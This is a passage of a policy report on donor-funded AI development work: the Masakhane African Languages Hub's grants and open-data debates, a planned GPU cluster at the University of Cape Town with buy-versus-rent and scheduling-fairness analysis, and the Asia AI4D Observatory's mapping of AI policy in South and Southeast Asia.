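The volunteers who started Masakhane, which means "to build together", in 2019 built translation systems and datasets for their own languages. Chair recalls being "laughed out of rooms" by people who thought Africans should get online before worrying about AI. She previously worked at the Mozilla Foundation on Common Voice, a project that collects donated recordings, and founded My Data Rights, a feminist initiative on data governance in Africa.

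The Masakhane Research Foundation, based in Kilifi, Kenya, is the legal home of the Masakhane African Languages Hub. In September 2025 the foundation received a 40-month grant of just under $5 million, according to the Gates Foundation's *Masakhane Research Foundation* (2025). The FCDO, IDRC and Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, also pay for the Hub's work. The Hub divides its work into data, research and innovation, and also tries to strengthen African institutions that do language research.

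Most of what the Hub produces will come from organisations to which it gives grants. Its 2025 call led to a shortlist of 93 applicants from 22 countries and four awards, according to The Sierra Leone Telegraph's *Masakhane Hub announces funding to bridge the AI gap*. The January 2026 call was more ambitious. As described by Onyeagoro (2026), in *Masakhane Hub Launches RFP to Build AI Datasets for 50 African Languages*, it had three parts:

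- recordings for speech recognition in 18 languages
- studies of how well models work in real African settings
- datasets of images, text and speech in 40 languages

The middle part stands out least but may be the most useful, because existing tests show so little about clinics or farms. The first part covers only 18 of the 50 languages, but the Hub was asking for large collections there, and the results from Kinyarwanda and Swahili suggest that this is sensible.

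LINGUA Africa, the call that Chair announced in New Delhi, opened in the spring with a deadline of 15 June. It is modelled partly on LINGUA Europe, which supports smaller European languages, iAfrica reports. HapaKenya's *Masakhane launches LINGUA Africa to fund African language AI* (2026) reports that applicants could ask for $50,000 to $250,000, along with credits for Microsoft's and Google's cloud services. Some winners receive only the credits. More than 800 organisations from 64 countries applied. The Hub announced 26 awards in August at Africa's main machine-learning conference, in Lagos, according to Brittle Paper's *Masakhane Names 26 Grantees for LINGUA Africa* (2026).

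The list in Microsoft's *LINGUA Africa Open Call* favours practical uses. At least ten of the 26 winning projects concern health, including a five-language speech dataset for maternal and child health at Makerere University in Uganda. Others cover legal advice for women in Malawi and farming advice in Kenya, and one is building an open resource for Tanzanian Sign Language. Five of the winners are based outside Africa, in the United States, France or the United Arab Emirates.

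The UK helps fund the January call through the FCDO, but its role in LINGUA Africa is less clear. The Masakhane African Languages Hub and Microsoft both list the partners as the Gates Foundation, Microsoft's AI for Good Lab and Google.org, and neither mentions the FCDO or IDRC. But the Digital Watch Observatory's summary of the New Delhi panel refers to "AI for Development partners" in the scheme, and AI4D's *LINGUA Africa* advertised the call. The FCDO helps fund the organisation that ran the competition, so it may have paid for some of the staff time, though that isn't enough to credit the UK with the 26 awards.

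### What the figure of 700 million means

The UK government still gives its 2023 figure of up to 700 million people, although the number of languages has fallen from 46 to 40. The Hub aims to reach 50 languages and one billion people by 2029. Microsoft says the LINGUA Africa projects include more than 50 languages, with over 500 million speakers.

Both British claims could be right, because removing the six missing languages would barely change a rounded total if those languages are small. The number 40 may come from the funders' plan that Brey described, which had the same number a year earlier. The Hub's billion people would be about three-quarters of the continent's population, which Cheney puts at 1.3 billion. LINGUA Africa covers as many languages as the Hub's target but half as many people, presumably because several of its languages are very small, such as Tjwao, an endangered language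 of Zimbabwe.

The number of people helped will be much smaller than any of these totals of speakers. Many Africans speak several languages, so adding up the speakers of each counts some people more than once. Some already use AI in English, French or Arabic and would gain little from another language. Others have no suitable phone or can't afford the data. Some will never hear of a tool, and some will try it once and give up because it doesn't work in their dialect.

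A service in a language may reach far fewer people than speak it. Suppose a language has 20 million speakers, and half of them have a phone that can run a new health service. If a tenth of that half try it and a quarter of those keep using it, the service has 250,000 regular users, or just over 1% of the speakers. That could still be a very good return on a grant of $250,000, but it is a count of users rather than speakers, and it doesn't show whether the users are any healthier.

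In the benchmark results, the best commercial models already handle text in Swahili and Yoruba almost as well as in English, and they would probably keep improving there without British aid. Public money can add more in speech, in models cheap enough for a clinic to run, and in languages that companies have ignored. Much of that work will reach fewer people per pound. A funder that judges the Hub by its number of speakers therefore gives it a reason to choose widely spoken languages such as Swahili, Hausa and Yoruba over the languages that most need its help.

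### The argument over open data

The Hub's January call required grantees to make all data, models and code freely available, according to Prime Progress' *African languages study grants now open*. Brey, whose foundation helps fund the Hub, told Cheney that the data should be "a global good" for anyone who builds models.

Much of this research depended on open data. Muchai and colleagues built their benchmark from six public collections. Digital Umuganda, a Rwandan organisation, supplied the Kinyarwanda recordings for an open competition, and two teams then used them to work out how much speech a model needs. If the data had been closed, each team would have had to collect its own or negotiate for access, which is hardest for small African laboratories.

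But anyone can use open data, including the largest companies. Uyi Stewart of Data.org, a non-profit that promotes using data for social good, warned in Cheney's article that without trained people in Africa such projects risk becoming extractive, with "Big Tech" downloading the datasets while communities see little benefit. A village could give its recordings away and later pay for a service that depends on them. Chair advised in her interview to "follow the money", and asked whether the people who provide the language data are also building the technology.

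Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a benefit. If a Californian company uses free Yoruba recordings to improve an assistant that millions of Yoruba speakers then use, those speakers benefit, even though the profits go abroad. That may satisfy people who care mainly about access, but it won't satisfy those who want Africa to have its own AI industry, because the free data has strengthened a competitor to local start-ups.

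African lawyers and researchers have proposed licences that fall between open and closed and aim to keep data available to the people openness was meant to help. The Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence, developed from work at universities in South Africa and Kenya, sets easier terms for users in Africa and other developing regions than for those in rich countries, who are expected to give something back. The Esethu licence, developed with a dataset of isiXhosa speech, lets African organisations use the data but requires outside companies to pay, and the income goes towards collecting more data.

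Such terms would be hard to enforce. Companies don't always disclose what they trained their models on, as Muchai and colleagues note, so a community may never learn that someone has broken its licence. Even if it did, it would need money to sue. Most of the burden would fall on honest users, including a student in Europe who has to work out whether a thesis counts as commercial. A tiered licence could also conflict with the January call if the Hub takes "freely available" to mean free for everyone.

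Licences also don't settle who has the right to grant permission, because a speaker can agree to the use of her own voice but doesn't own the language. Chair has met communities in which younger people wanted to digitise their language and their elders refused, some because they saw secrecy as protection. She suggests involving state-recognised language councils and asking each community how it normally gives consent. If people still say no, she thinks the project should record the refusal and stop. She admits she has no general answer for divided communities.

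## Building a shared computing cluster in Cape Town

A laboratory with 200 good hours of recorded Luganda still needs GPUs to train a model on them, and few African researchers have their own. The most widely repeated evidence is in Tsado and Lee's *Only five percent of Africa’s AI talent has the compute power* (2024), a guest post for the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP). It covers 11,000 data scientists on Zindi, an African platform for machine-learning competitions. One percent had GPUs on their own premises, 4% paid for time on machines in a cloud provider's data centre, and the other 95% used ordinary laptops or Google Colab, which offers free but limited access to GPUs. A developer in a rich country could adjust a model every 30 minutes during training, while an African counterpart might wait up to six days.

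These figures are a rough guide. Zindi's members probably include students and hobbyists who have little need for a large machine, and Tsado and Lee lead organisations that would benefit from more spending on compute. *Africa's AI moment* (Tsado and Miller, 2025) and *Take the Train* (Manouan, Anagbah and colleagues, 2026) repeat the 5% figure without measuring it again.

Newer measurements count machines instead of people. Manouan and colleagues listed Africa's main GPU-equipped research systems as of September 2025. Senegal's Taouey had 48 GPUs, South Africa's Lengau 36 and Morocco's Toubkal about 32, while systems in Côte d'Ivoire and Tunisia had 24 and eight. More than two-thirds of these roughly 148 GPUs were models from 2017 or earlier, which can't run some of the techniques that make today's models efficient. The list excludes undocumented private machines. In April 2026, ThisDay's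 *Despite Infrastructure Growth, Africa Accounts for Less Than 1% of Global Compute* reported a conference speaker's estimate that Africa had roughly 0.2% of the world's AI compute.

Supply has grown quickly since then. In June 2026, a machine in Cape Town entered the TOP500 ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers in 36th place. It is owned by Cassava Technologies, an African telecoms and data-centre company. The machine has 2,000 GPUs, according to *Infrastructure fundamental for Africa to realise AI ambitions* (Tredger, 2026). That is over 13 times as many as all the systems on the 2025 list combined.

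Tsado and Miller estimate the unmet demand for training models in Africa at 7 million GPU-hours over three years. A GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour. Cassava's machine could supply all 7 million in under five months if it did nothing else, so by late 2026 a lack of chips no longer fully explained the continent's shortage. They also report that many African data centres have under-used racks.

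Price keeps many researchers from using existing machines. Cloud companies usually charge in dollars and expect a credit card. Manouan and colleagues note that only about 4% of people in sub-Saharan Africa had one in 2021. Public machines are cheaper but full. Lengau, the national research cluster, was running at 100% of capacity, according to an undated ITWeb report, and the University of Cape Town (UCT) describes its own cluster as increasingly oversubscribed.

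### What the university plans to build

The Compute Initiative will put GPU servers, several petabytes (millions of gigabytes) of storage and fast networking into a data centre that the University of Cape Town recently refurbished. Besides African-language models, ITWeb's *UCT to host continent’s largest university AI cluster* (2026) lists climate models, disease forecasts and astronomical simulations among the intended uses.

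The cluster will run on two free software packages, OpenStack and Ceph. OpenStack divides a pool of servers into virtual machines, so each research group can have its own set-up without disturbing the others. Ceph keeps duplicate data across many disks, so files survive if a disk breaks. UCT staff know both from ilifu, a research cloud that has served astronomers and biologists since 2015 and has more than 600 active users. Their experience makes a technical failure less likely, but it is weaker evidence that a language researcher in Malawi will find the new system easy to use, because ilifu's users mostly come from a few data-heavy sciences.

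Two features are meant for researchers elsewhere in Africa. Those with unreliable internet will be able to prepare a job offline, send it when they have a connection and collect the results later. Researchers will also log in with their existing university accounts. Under this arrangement, called federated log-in, the home university confirms their identity, so UCT doesn't have to issue and check hundreds of separate passwords.

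The cluster is due to be running by March 2027. The university expects about 100 active users in the first year and aims for 300, across at least five institutions, by the end of the third. The team held its first project workshop on 7 and 8 May. According to *African Compute Initiative's inception workshop advances shared vision for AI infrastructure* (Thwani, 2026), it still had to refine the technical design in late June. That left nine months to finish the design and to order, install and test the hardware, and Tsado and Miller warn that small African buyers face long delivery times.

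UCT has given no GPU count in its March plan or in Thwani's report, but its budget of about US$6 million allows a guess. Manouan and colleagues priced a server with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs at $300,000 to $500,000 in 2025. If UCT spends half the budget on such servers, it could buy six to ten of them, or 48 to 80 GPUs.

A cluster of 64 GPUs in use 80% of the time would provide about 450,000 GPU-hours a year. Split among 300 people, that is about four hours a day each on one GPU. This would be a large improvement for someone who now relies on Colab, though a single ambitious project could use up the share of dozens of people.

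### Buying GPUs or renting them

Tsado and Lee argue for buying hardware rather than cloud credits. They estimate that $1 million of cloud credits would give ten start-ups one GPU each for five hours a day over two years. The same money spent on hardware would support 15 start-ups at ten hours a day for five years, or seven and a half times as many GPU-hours.

The result depends on a very high rental price. Tsado and Lee assume that a start-up pays $5,000 a month for about 150 hours on one A100, an older Nvidia GPU, which works out to $33 an hour. Manouan and colleagues found that a server with eight A100s rented for $7 to $40 an hour, or about $0.90 to $5 per GPU. On Tsado and Lee's own figures for hardware, buying is cheaper than renting only if the rental price is above about $3.65 an hour.

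Manouan and colleagues favour renting for now. Their example is a team of four that needs one eight-GPU server. Owning an H100 server for three years costs $800,000 to $1 million, including power, maintenance and technical staff. Renting one for 70% of the time costs $103,000 to $600,000 a year, or roughly $310,000 to $1.8 million over three years. The ranges overlap so much that the choice of supplier could determine which option is cheaper. The example also counts the whole cost of technicians, $120,000 to $200,000 a year, against a single server. A university that already runs a data centre can spread that cost over many servers.

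Buying and renting GPUs may cost about the same over three years for a cluster like UCT's. If $3 million buys 64 GPUs, they provide about 1.7 million GPU-hours. The same sum would rent about 1.4 million at $2.20 an hour, roughly the lowest price Manouan and colleagues mention for H100s reserved in advance. Electricity and cooling could use up most of the difference. Buying would then be cheaper if the machines stay useful into a fourth and fifth year, but a late opening or idle machines would favour renting.

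Manouan and colleagues deliberately left control, data security and unreliable internet out of their calculations. Tsado and Lee add that cloud credits tend to run out within months, and that people who only rent don't learn to install and manage a cluster. Aid funding provides another reason to buy, because rented time stops when the grant does, while a purchased server can stay in use if someone can pay to run it.

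Renting GPUs no longer requires sending data abroad. CloudAfrica's *H200 Powered AI Infrastructure*, a sales page, advertises recent Nvidia GPUs in South African data centres at prices in rand. A funder can also pay for researchers who have no credit card. The Rockefeller Foundation (2025) has arranged for several of its grantees in eight African countries to use Cassava's GPUs. ITWeb Africa's *AISCA launches to close Africa’s AI compute gap* reports that Cassava has also given seed money to a foundation with similar aims.

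IDRC has also left open the option of renting computing power. In its project description, it promises access to "both cloud-based and on-premises computing resources", although UCT plans to concentrate on the machine in Cape Town.

### Speed, storage and people

Participants at the May workshop preferred a simple system that works from the first day to a more complex one with a higher top speed. Rob Simmonds, a systems administrator at ilifu, gave a financial reason, according to Thwani: "The largest depreciation in a cluster comes in the first 18 months." GPUs lose value as newer ones come out, even if nobody has used them. Simmonds gave no rate, but if $3 million of hardware lost half its value in those 18 months, each month it sat in boxes or failed to start would waste about $83,000.

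Top speed is also a poor measure of what a cluster can do. It is given in petaflops, a unit of calculations per second, or in exaflops, which are a thousand times larger. TOP500 lists Cassava's 2,000 GPUs at 77.8 petaflops. The companies behind a planned South African cloud with about 400 GPUs advertise 7.2 exaflops, which would make it more than 90 times as fast with a fifth of the chips. Newer chips explain only a little of this difference. TOP500 tests machines on high-precision arithmetic, while AI models can use less precise numbers, which GPUs process far faster. The companies didn't say which precision their figure refers to, as tech.africa's *400 NVIDIA GPUs to power a South African AI cloud* (2026) points out.

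If the disks deliver files too slowly, expensive GPUs sit idle. For users outside Cape Town, sending data to the cluster may be the slower step. A thousand hours of uncompressed speech, at the quality speech models commonly use, takes up about 115 gigabytes. Sending it over a steady connection of 10 megabits a second takes more than a day. Preparing jobs offline helps when a laboratory only needs to send short instructions, but one with a weak connection may still have to post its data on a hard drive.

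The workshop treated user support as part of the design. Besides hiring its four technical staff, UCT plans to run training workshops, particularly for early-career researchers. By the third year, each of the four would have 75 users to support, and they will also have to replace disks, update software and deal with security. A beginner's badly written program can occupy a GPU for days while hardly using it, so an hour of a technician's help may free more computing time than buying more hardware would add.

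The cluster also needs a plan for the end of its hardware's life. UCT intends to include it in the university's normal computer replacement cycle and may charge industrial partners for using it. Old machines can still be useful for teaching. CSIR's *Retired supercomputers power Africa's problem-solver pipeline* describes how South Africa's national computing centre has passed equipment on to South African universities and to ten other African countries.

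### How a scheduler shares the cluster

To run a program on a research cluster, users normally submit a job, stating how many GPUs it needs and for how long. A program called a scheduler then puts the job in a queue. UCT's existing cluster uses Slurm, a common scheduler (UCT, 2025).

The scheduler gives each job a priority, which usually rises with waiting time and falls if the user has recently used a lot of computing time. When GPUs become free, it starts the highest-priority job that fits. Suppose the next job needs eight GPUs, but only two are free and the other six will be busy for four more hours. The scheduler can let a smaller job use the two free GPUs if it will finish within four hours. This is called backfilling, and it keeps GPUs from sitting idle without delaying the larger job.

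Administrators choose the rules for priority, so they decide who waits. At the workshop, Georgina Rakotonirainy, a statistician at UCT, named four kinds of fairness that they might aim for:

- Proportional fairness gives each user an equal share of the computing time.
- Temporal fairness makes everyone wait equally long.
- Institutional fairness gives each university equal access.
- Social fairness makes room for underrepresented communities.

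She warned that they can conflict. The invented example below shows how, using a cluster that gives out 30,000 GPU-hours each month to 100 users at three universities.

| University | Users | Equal share per user | Equal share per university | Half by each rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 18,000 hours (300 each) | 10,000 hours (167 each) | 14,000 hours (233 each) |
| B | 30 | 9,000 hours (300 each) | 10,000 hours (333 each) | 9,500 hours (317 each) |
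| C | 10 | 3,000 hours (300 each) | 10,000 hours (1,000 each) | 6,500 hours (650 each) |

Under proportional fairness, every researcher gets 300 hours, so University A gets six times as many hours in total as University C. Under institutional fairness, the universities get equal totals, but each researcher at C gets six times as many hours as one at A. Allocating half the hours by each method reduces both inequalities without eliminating them.

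There is a case for favouring C. It may have only ten users because its researchers never had a machine to learn on, in which case dividing the time by the current number of users would perpetuate that lack of access. But if those ten people can use only 4,000 of their 10,000 hours, the other 6,000 are wasted unless A and B may use them, because idle GPU-hours can't be saved for later.

Under temporal fairness, a job that needs 32 GPUs should start as promptly as a job that needs one, so the scheduler has to keep GPUs idle until enough are free. Social fairness requires deciding who counts as underrepresented, and perhaps reserving a block of hours for them.

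UCT could meet its targets of 300 users and five institutions with 280 people in Cape Town and five at each of four other universities, so the targets don't ensure that access is spread evenly. The team studying how researchers use the cluster, led by Annette Hübschle at UCT, will also develop tools for dividing its time fairly. Until UCT publishes its rules, the number of GPU-hours each institution receives will be a better guide to who benefits than the number of accounts.

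### What the solar panels can power

UCT plans to install solar panels with a peak output of about 180 kilowatts on its upper campus. It expects them to generate 220 to 240 megawatt-hours a year. A year has 8,760 hours, so the average output is:

230,000 kilowatt-hours ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 26 kilowatts

Nvidia rates its eight-GPU B200 server at a maximum of about 14 kilowatts, so on average the panels could run one such server and most of a second, with nothing left for cooling. Tredger reports that Boyd Chislett of Cassava told a conference in November that Africa would need over 100 megawatts for 40,000 GPUs. That is about 20 kilowatts for every eight GPUs, presumably including cooling and other equipment. At that rate, a 64-GPU cluster would need 160 kilowatts, and the panels would supply about a sixth of its electricity over a year.

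The solar panels also produce nothing at night, when a training job has to keep running, so they can't protect the cluster from power cuts. The university hasn't said that the panels will power the cluster, so it would be wrong to call it solar-powered. The university claims they will offset roughly 200 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, which is plausible because South Africa burns so much coal to make electricity.

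Commercial operators in South Africa build on a much larger scale. According to UCT's *The wheeling and dealing behind South Africa’s AI factories*, the data-centre company Teraco has built a 120-megawatt solar plant in the Free State, more than 600 times the size of the one planned for the campus.

### A small public cluster beside large private ones

The university expects to have Africa's largest GPU cluster dedicated to AI research in a higher education institution. With 48 or more GPUs, the cluster would surpass Toubkal, which belongs to a Moroccan university but also serves other sciences. It would still be far smaller than the commercial machines of 2026.

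| System | GPUs | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Cassava, Cape Town | 2,000 | Ranked by TOP500 in June 2026 |
| Stratos Lab cloud, South Africa | More than 400 | Deployment announced in August 2026 |
| Compute Initiative, Cape Town | Unpublished; perhaps 48 to 80 | In design in June 2026 |
| Taouey, Senegal | 48 | In use by September 2025 |
| Lengau, South Africa | 36 | In use by September 2025 |
| Toubkal, Morocco | About 32 | In use by September 2025 |

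Companies in this field often announce hardware before it is in place. In November 2025, Cassava's chairman said the company had acquired 12,000 GPUs (Mzekandaba, 2025). A year later, the company cited 2,000 in Cape Town. The Stratos Lab project has a site and a supplier (also described by Moyo, 2026, in *Local AI cloud project puts over 400 Nvidia GPUs to work*), but its partners gave no opening date.

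Jonathan Shock, who leads the Compute Initiative, has said that it will let African researchers "work at the frontier of AI". The cluster is too small to train the largest models, however. According to Manouan and colleagues, Meta used 16,000 H100s for about three months to train Llama 3 405B, a large model from 2024. The same work would take 64 H100s more than 60 years. The cluster would suit people adapting existing models to a new language or task, which needs far less computing time. Manouan and colleagues recommend this approach for most African developers.

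For such work, a small public cluster has some advantages. It can serve students and researchers who will never be profitable customers, and its staff can spend an afternoon helping a beginner. A hospital may be more willing to share patients' records with a university than with a company. UCT also promises to publish a case study and instructions for other African universities that want to build something similar. If three or four of them do, the initiative will have achieved more than it could with its own GPUs alone.

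One argument against building the cluster is that a funder could instead rent time on Cassava's machine in the same city and leave the repairs, electricity bill and loss in value to a company. Manouan and colleagues think buying AI hardware is "hardly justifiable" without a rigorous business plan, especially where skilled staff are scarce and basic needs such as health care compete for the money. When they collected their data, Cassava's machine wasn't yet running. A single site would also make every user depend on one university's power supply, budget and priorities.

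Other public bodies are trying different arrangements. UNDP's *Africa's AI Moment* describes a plan for small GPU centres in several places for local start-ups and universities. Nigeria has proposed that African countries pool their machines (Whitehead, 2026, *Nigeria Proposes Pooling Africa's Compute for Large-Scale AI Work*). Finland has offered to help South African researchers use its Lumi supercomputer (van Rooyen, 2026, *A Finnish supercomputer could help close South Africa's AI computing gap*).

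UCT could combine several of these options. It would use its own GPUs for teaching, everyday experiments and sensitive data, and set aside money to rent a few hundred more for the occasional large job. This would fit IDRC's description of the project, and UCT would not have to buy a machine big enough for its busiest week but half idle for the rest of the year.

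## Tracking AI policy and projects across Asia

The Asia AI4D Observatory will mainly produce advice, and won't own a computing cluster or a large collection of recordings. A policy observatory collects laws, statistics and examples from many countries, compares them and shares what it learns with governments, companies and campaigners. It can't license an AI system, fine a company, stop a ministry from buying a bad product or penalise a government for ignoring its reports.

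Such a body can still be useful, because many governments write AI rules with very few specialists. In *South Asia's smallest states taught the biggest lessons in AI this year*, Shareef (2026) writes that few small states can staff a specialist regulator or negotiate with global technology companies as equals. He is a former minister of state in the Maldives and led the work on its digital identity system. An official in that position could save months if somebody had already collected information on what neighbouring countries had tried.

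### Four organisations and six enablers

LIRNEasia, based in Colombo, leads the Observatory with three partners. The JustJobs Network studies employment and, according to LIRNEasia, held a meeting in New Delhi in January 2026 on AI and workers' rights. EngageMedia, a digital-rights group, documented 74 incidents involving AI and other new technologies in 2025 and publishes regular reports on Myanmar's military government. The East-West Management Institute, an American non-profit, works on law and civil society.

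LIRNEasia plans to map countries by six "enablers", the conditions that useful AI depends on. Roughly, they cover:

- **Data:** which datasets exist, and who may use them
- **Compute:** whether researchers and companies can get processing power at a price they can pay
- **Algorithms:** whether suitable models exist, including for local languages
- **Skills and labour:** who can build and use AI, and what it does to jobs
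- **Innovation and investment climate:** whether new companies can find money and customers
- **Policy and regulation:** which rules apply, and whether anyone enforces them

A single grade for a country can hide that it is strong in one area and weak in another. Shareef describes how DHI InnoTech is building a national AI platform for Bhutan, connected to a national data store. In its first phase, the platform will send requests to models that run elsewhere, and moving to GPUs inside Bhutan depends on funding. Bhutan could therefore do well on data and badly on compute.

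India's position in two recent rankings shows the same problem. It came 27th in the Government AI Readiness Index and in the top three of Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy Index, according to telecomlive's *India's AI ambition risks outrunning its readiness*. The first index gives weight to governance and civil service ability, and the second to talent, research and start-ups.

Two indices that use the same data can rank countries in opposite orders if they weight the data differently. Suppose country A scores 80 for compute and 40 for policy, and country B scores 40 and 70. If both subjects count equally, A leads by 60 to 55. If policy counts twice as much, B leads by 60 to 53. LIRNEasia is starting with a study of the existing indices and their gaps, which seems wiser than adding another ranking.

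### The three-year plan and its first results

| Period | Main tasks |
|---|---|
| Year 1 | Map the six enablers, compare AI indices, set up a community of practice and write a framework for evaluating responsible AI projects |
| Years 2 and 3 | Work with governments on policy, run training and "scope-a-thons" for developers, and hold at least one large regional meeting |
| All three years | Update the benchmarks, the maps and a collection of AI use cases |

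A community of practice is a group of people with similar jobs who meet to share what they have learned. The scope-a-thons are presumably events where developers work out what a problem requires before building anything. The four organisations also plan to include the priorities of women, disabled people and Indigenous communities in selected countries, and to consider how much water, energy and land AI uses.

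The Observatory will have to be selective about the rest of its work too. If it spread its budget evenly over the 19 countries of South and Southeast Asia, each would get a little over CAD50,000 a year, which might pay for one researcher and some travel. It could produce brief profiles of every country or detailed advice for four or five, but probably not both.

By early December 2026, ten months after the launch, no study seems to have appeared under the Observatory's own name. On 18 September, LIRNEasia was still looking for a firm to build the public website, a searchable library of evidence and examples, with bids due by 29 September (Perera, 2026, *Request for Proposals*). This is a slow start, but the first year's plan is mostly research, and mapping studies take time.

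LIRNEasia had experience researching AI policy in Asia before the Observatory began. *Responsible AI in Asia* (2025) was its draft regional report for the Global Index on Responsible AI, with case studies of individual countries. A 2024 report on data protection in South and Southeast Asia, listed in LIRNEasia's *Responsible AI Archives*, examined how existing laws deal with the risks of AI. Neither report is a result of the new grant.

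The collection of use cases will need more upkeep than the reports. In May 2026, the Maldives held a seven-day public vote on which government AI projects to build first. Five institutions proposed 23 projects. The vote made up 30% of each project's score, and an expert jury and a live audience decided the rest. Shareef could not find the final voting results or a public account of which systems had since gone into service. An official in Nepal would learn much more from a short note on which projects people were using a year later, and why the others had stalled, than from copies of the 23 descriptions.

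### Laws, drafts and voluntary guides

In December 2025, Vietnam became the first country in Southeast Asia to pass a general AI law. Several others have draft laws, sector rules or voluntary guidance. Shareef's survey covers most of the South Asian countries in the table.

| Country | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Vietnam | General AI law, passed in December 2025 |
| Singapore | Existing laws, with voluntary guidance and testing tools |
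| India | Existing laws, with voluntary guidelines from November 2025 |
| Pakistan | National policy approved in July 2025, then stalled |
| Bangladesh | Second draft of a national policy published in February; a new committee redrafting it |
| Maldives | AI bill announced in April, but not on parliament's public list in early December |
| Sri Lanka | AI policy framework for higher education, launched in May |
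| Nepal | Court policy that allows AI assistance but leaves judgments to judges |

Pakistan made little progress on its AI policy after the cabinet approved it. The government was still revising the membership of the council meant to oversee the policy, and the provinces hadn't answered requests for their views. In February 2026 the ministry asked for nominations to the council, but by the end of the year Shareef could find no public record of its members or meetings. Bangladesh's February draft proposed impact assessments for high-risk systems and remedies for people harmed by automated decisions. In November the government gave a new committee of 16 about six weeks to produce another draft.

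Shareef concludes that narrow rules progressed in 2026 while broad frameworks were delayed. If he is right, the Observatory might achieve more by helping a court or a university regulator than by drafting another national strategy. But narrow rules leave gaps. For example, a policy for judges does not help a farmer whose loan application an automated system wrongly rejected.

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) published a voluntary guide to AI governance and ethics in 2024. Its members went further on 14 November 2026 by signing the Digital Economy Framework Agreement in Manila. *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement* (Cepeda, 2026) reports that the agreement sets common rules on digital trade, data flows, payments, cybersecurity and AI, which countries will adopt at different speeds. *ASEAN members sign digital economic framework agreement* (Ariffin, 2026)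 describes it as the first legally binding pact of its kind to cover a whole region.

ASEAN hopes to start in early 2027. *Asean's economic agenda gets big push as ministers seal concrete outcomes* (Ranosa-Joshi, 2026) reports that the agreement enters into force 180 days after signing, which would be 13 May. The agreement binds governments, so it will mostly affect companies in Jakarta or Manila through national laws. Somebody will need to track how each member turns the common rules into national law, and the Observatory is well placed to do it.

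The region's own budgets for such work are small. ASEAN's *Call for Research Project Proposals* (2026) offered $1.2 million in total for AI research across its member states, a little over half of the Observatory's funding.

Like the Observatory, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries, advises governments on AI. Its toolkit helps them map their AI policies and choose priorities, and is designed not to rank them. *From dialogue to delivery* (Russo, O'Connor, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) describes a year of workshops on AI policy with Southeast Asian officials, which Japan and the UK supported. The officials no longer wanted help defining principles and instead asked which measures to take first, how to coordinate ministries and how to adapt the toolkit to their own countries.

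Britain is therefore supporting two efforts to advise some of the same governments. There is also *AI Governance In South Asia*, in which the Centre for Responsible AI at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras compares five countries. Merl Chandana, who leads LIRNEasia's work on data and algorithms, reviewed a draft, so the researchers at least know of each other's work. The Observatory can add most where the OECD's workshops don't reach, in South Asia and among civil-society groups and developers, while another general guide to AI principles would add little.

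### What advice might look like in Sri Lanka

Sri Lanka has a national AI strategy for 2024 to 2028 and its new framework for universities. LIRNEasia is based there, so its researchers have already written about several of the six enablers in the country.

Ashwini Natesan, a research fellow at LIRNEasia, argued in May 2026 that Sri Lanka should settle how it collects, shares and protects data before it concentrates on advanced AI. The country passed a data protection act in 2022, but a law on personal data doesn't establish whether a hospital may share anonymised scans with a start-up, or whether a developer may train a model on copyrighted newspapers. The obvious advice is for each ministry to list its datasets and state who may use them and on what terms, but an adviser would first need to know how many of those datasets are complete enough to be worth sharing.

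Sri Lanka faces the same choice between buying and renting compute as the University of Cape Town, with a smaller research community to share the cost. Bhutan's plan to begin with outside models is a reasonable precedent. Sri Lanka could rent computing time for its universities under contracts that allow a change of supplier. To decide whether to buy machines later, the government would need to know how many GPUs universities already have, how long they sit idle and what researchers pay elsewhere.

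Sri Lanka's case for public spending on language models differs between Tamil and Sinhala. Tamil also has tens of millions of speakers in India, so Sri Lanka can use work done there, with some checking for local vocabulary. Sinhala has few speakers outside the island, so foreign companies have less reason to improve their models' Sinhala. *Roundtable Discussion on AI, Media and Misinformation* (Ameresekere, 2026) reports that LIRNEasia held a public panel on models for local languages in Colombo in November. Before paying for a Sinhala model, the government should test the latest commercial ones on questions from a clinic or a tax office, because models' rapid improvement in Yoruba suggests that one built to fill a gap in 2026 could be redundant by 2028.

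Predictions about jobs are harder to use. *Measuring AI exposure in the labour market* (Ekanayake, 2026) reports on a LIRNEasia seminar about studies that estimate how much of a country's work AI could affect. These studies define AI in different ways and often apply labour data from one region to another. A bookkeeper in Colombo may do different tasks from one in Chicago, so a retraining programme based on American task lists could prepare Sri Lankans for the wrong change. A survey of what Sri Lankan workers do, including those without formal contracts, should come before any retraining target.

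The evidence on innovation is mostly expert opinion. Chandana told a Sri Lankan newspaper in December 2025 that companies were already using AI in health, retail, transport, finance and e-commerce, although few people noticed because the country has no large AI firms. He is probably right, but a minister can't learn from his remark what is holding the other companies back. A start-up fund would help companies that lack capital but do little for those that can't find engineers or whose customers won't pay.

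Chandana also called for Sri Lanka to move from discussing AI policy to carrying it out. For the national strategy, that means assigning each promise to a ministry, with a budget and a deadline. An Observatory report could compare these arrangements with Pakistan's record.

Most of this evidence comes from LIRNEasia's own staff. They know the country well, but if they relied on this evidence for the Observatory's profile, they would be checking their own earlier views. Official statistics, company surveys and researchers from the other three organisations would make the advice more trustworthy. The method will be harder to apply in Laos or Timor-Leste, where LIRNEasia has no comparable body of work.

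### What the African Observatory and the policy hubs did

AI4D has tried this kind of work before. The African Observatory on Responsible AI belongs to the Global Center on AI Governance, a research organisation that receives money from IDRC and the FCDO. The Center's *GCG Annual Report* (2026) describes research, teaching and diplomacy. The Center's researchers added questions on AI to a national survey of 3,095 South Africans and found that around two-thirds had a very limited idea of what the term meant. They also built an interactive map of African AI projects, much like the collection planned for Asia, and a free online course attracted more than 1,000 people.

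The center also runs the secretariat of a network of policymakers from India, Indonesia and five African countries (Rwanda, South Africa, Ghana, Kenya and Uganda). Members met privately at the New Delhi summit to discuss infrastructure, regulation and safety. The Asian Observatory can use the network to exchange ideas with African officials.

The policy hubs in Senegal, Kenya and South Africa work more directly with governments, each in its own region. Niyel, the advocacy firm that runs the Senegalese hub, explains to French-speaking governments what they could gain or lose from AI policy. The African Union's development agency, which AI4D also funds, holds round tables and assesses what individual countries need.

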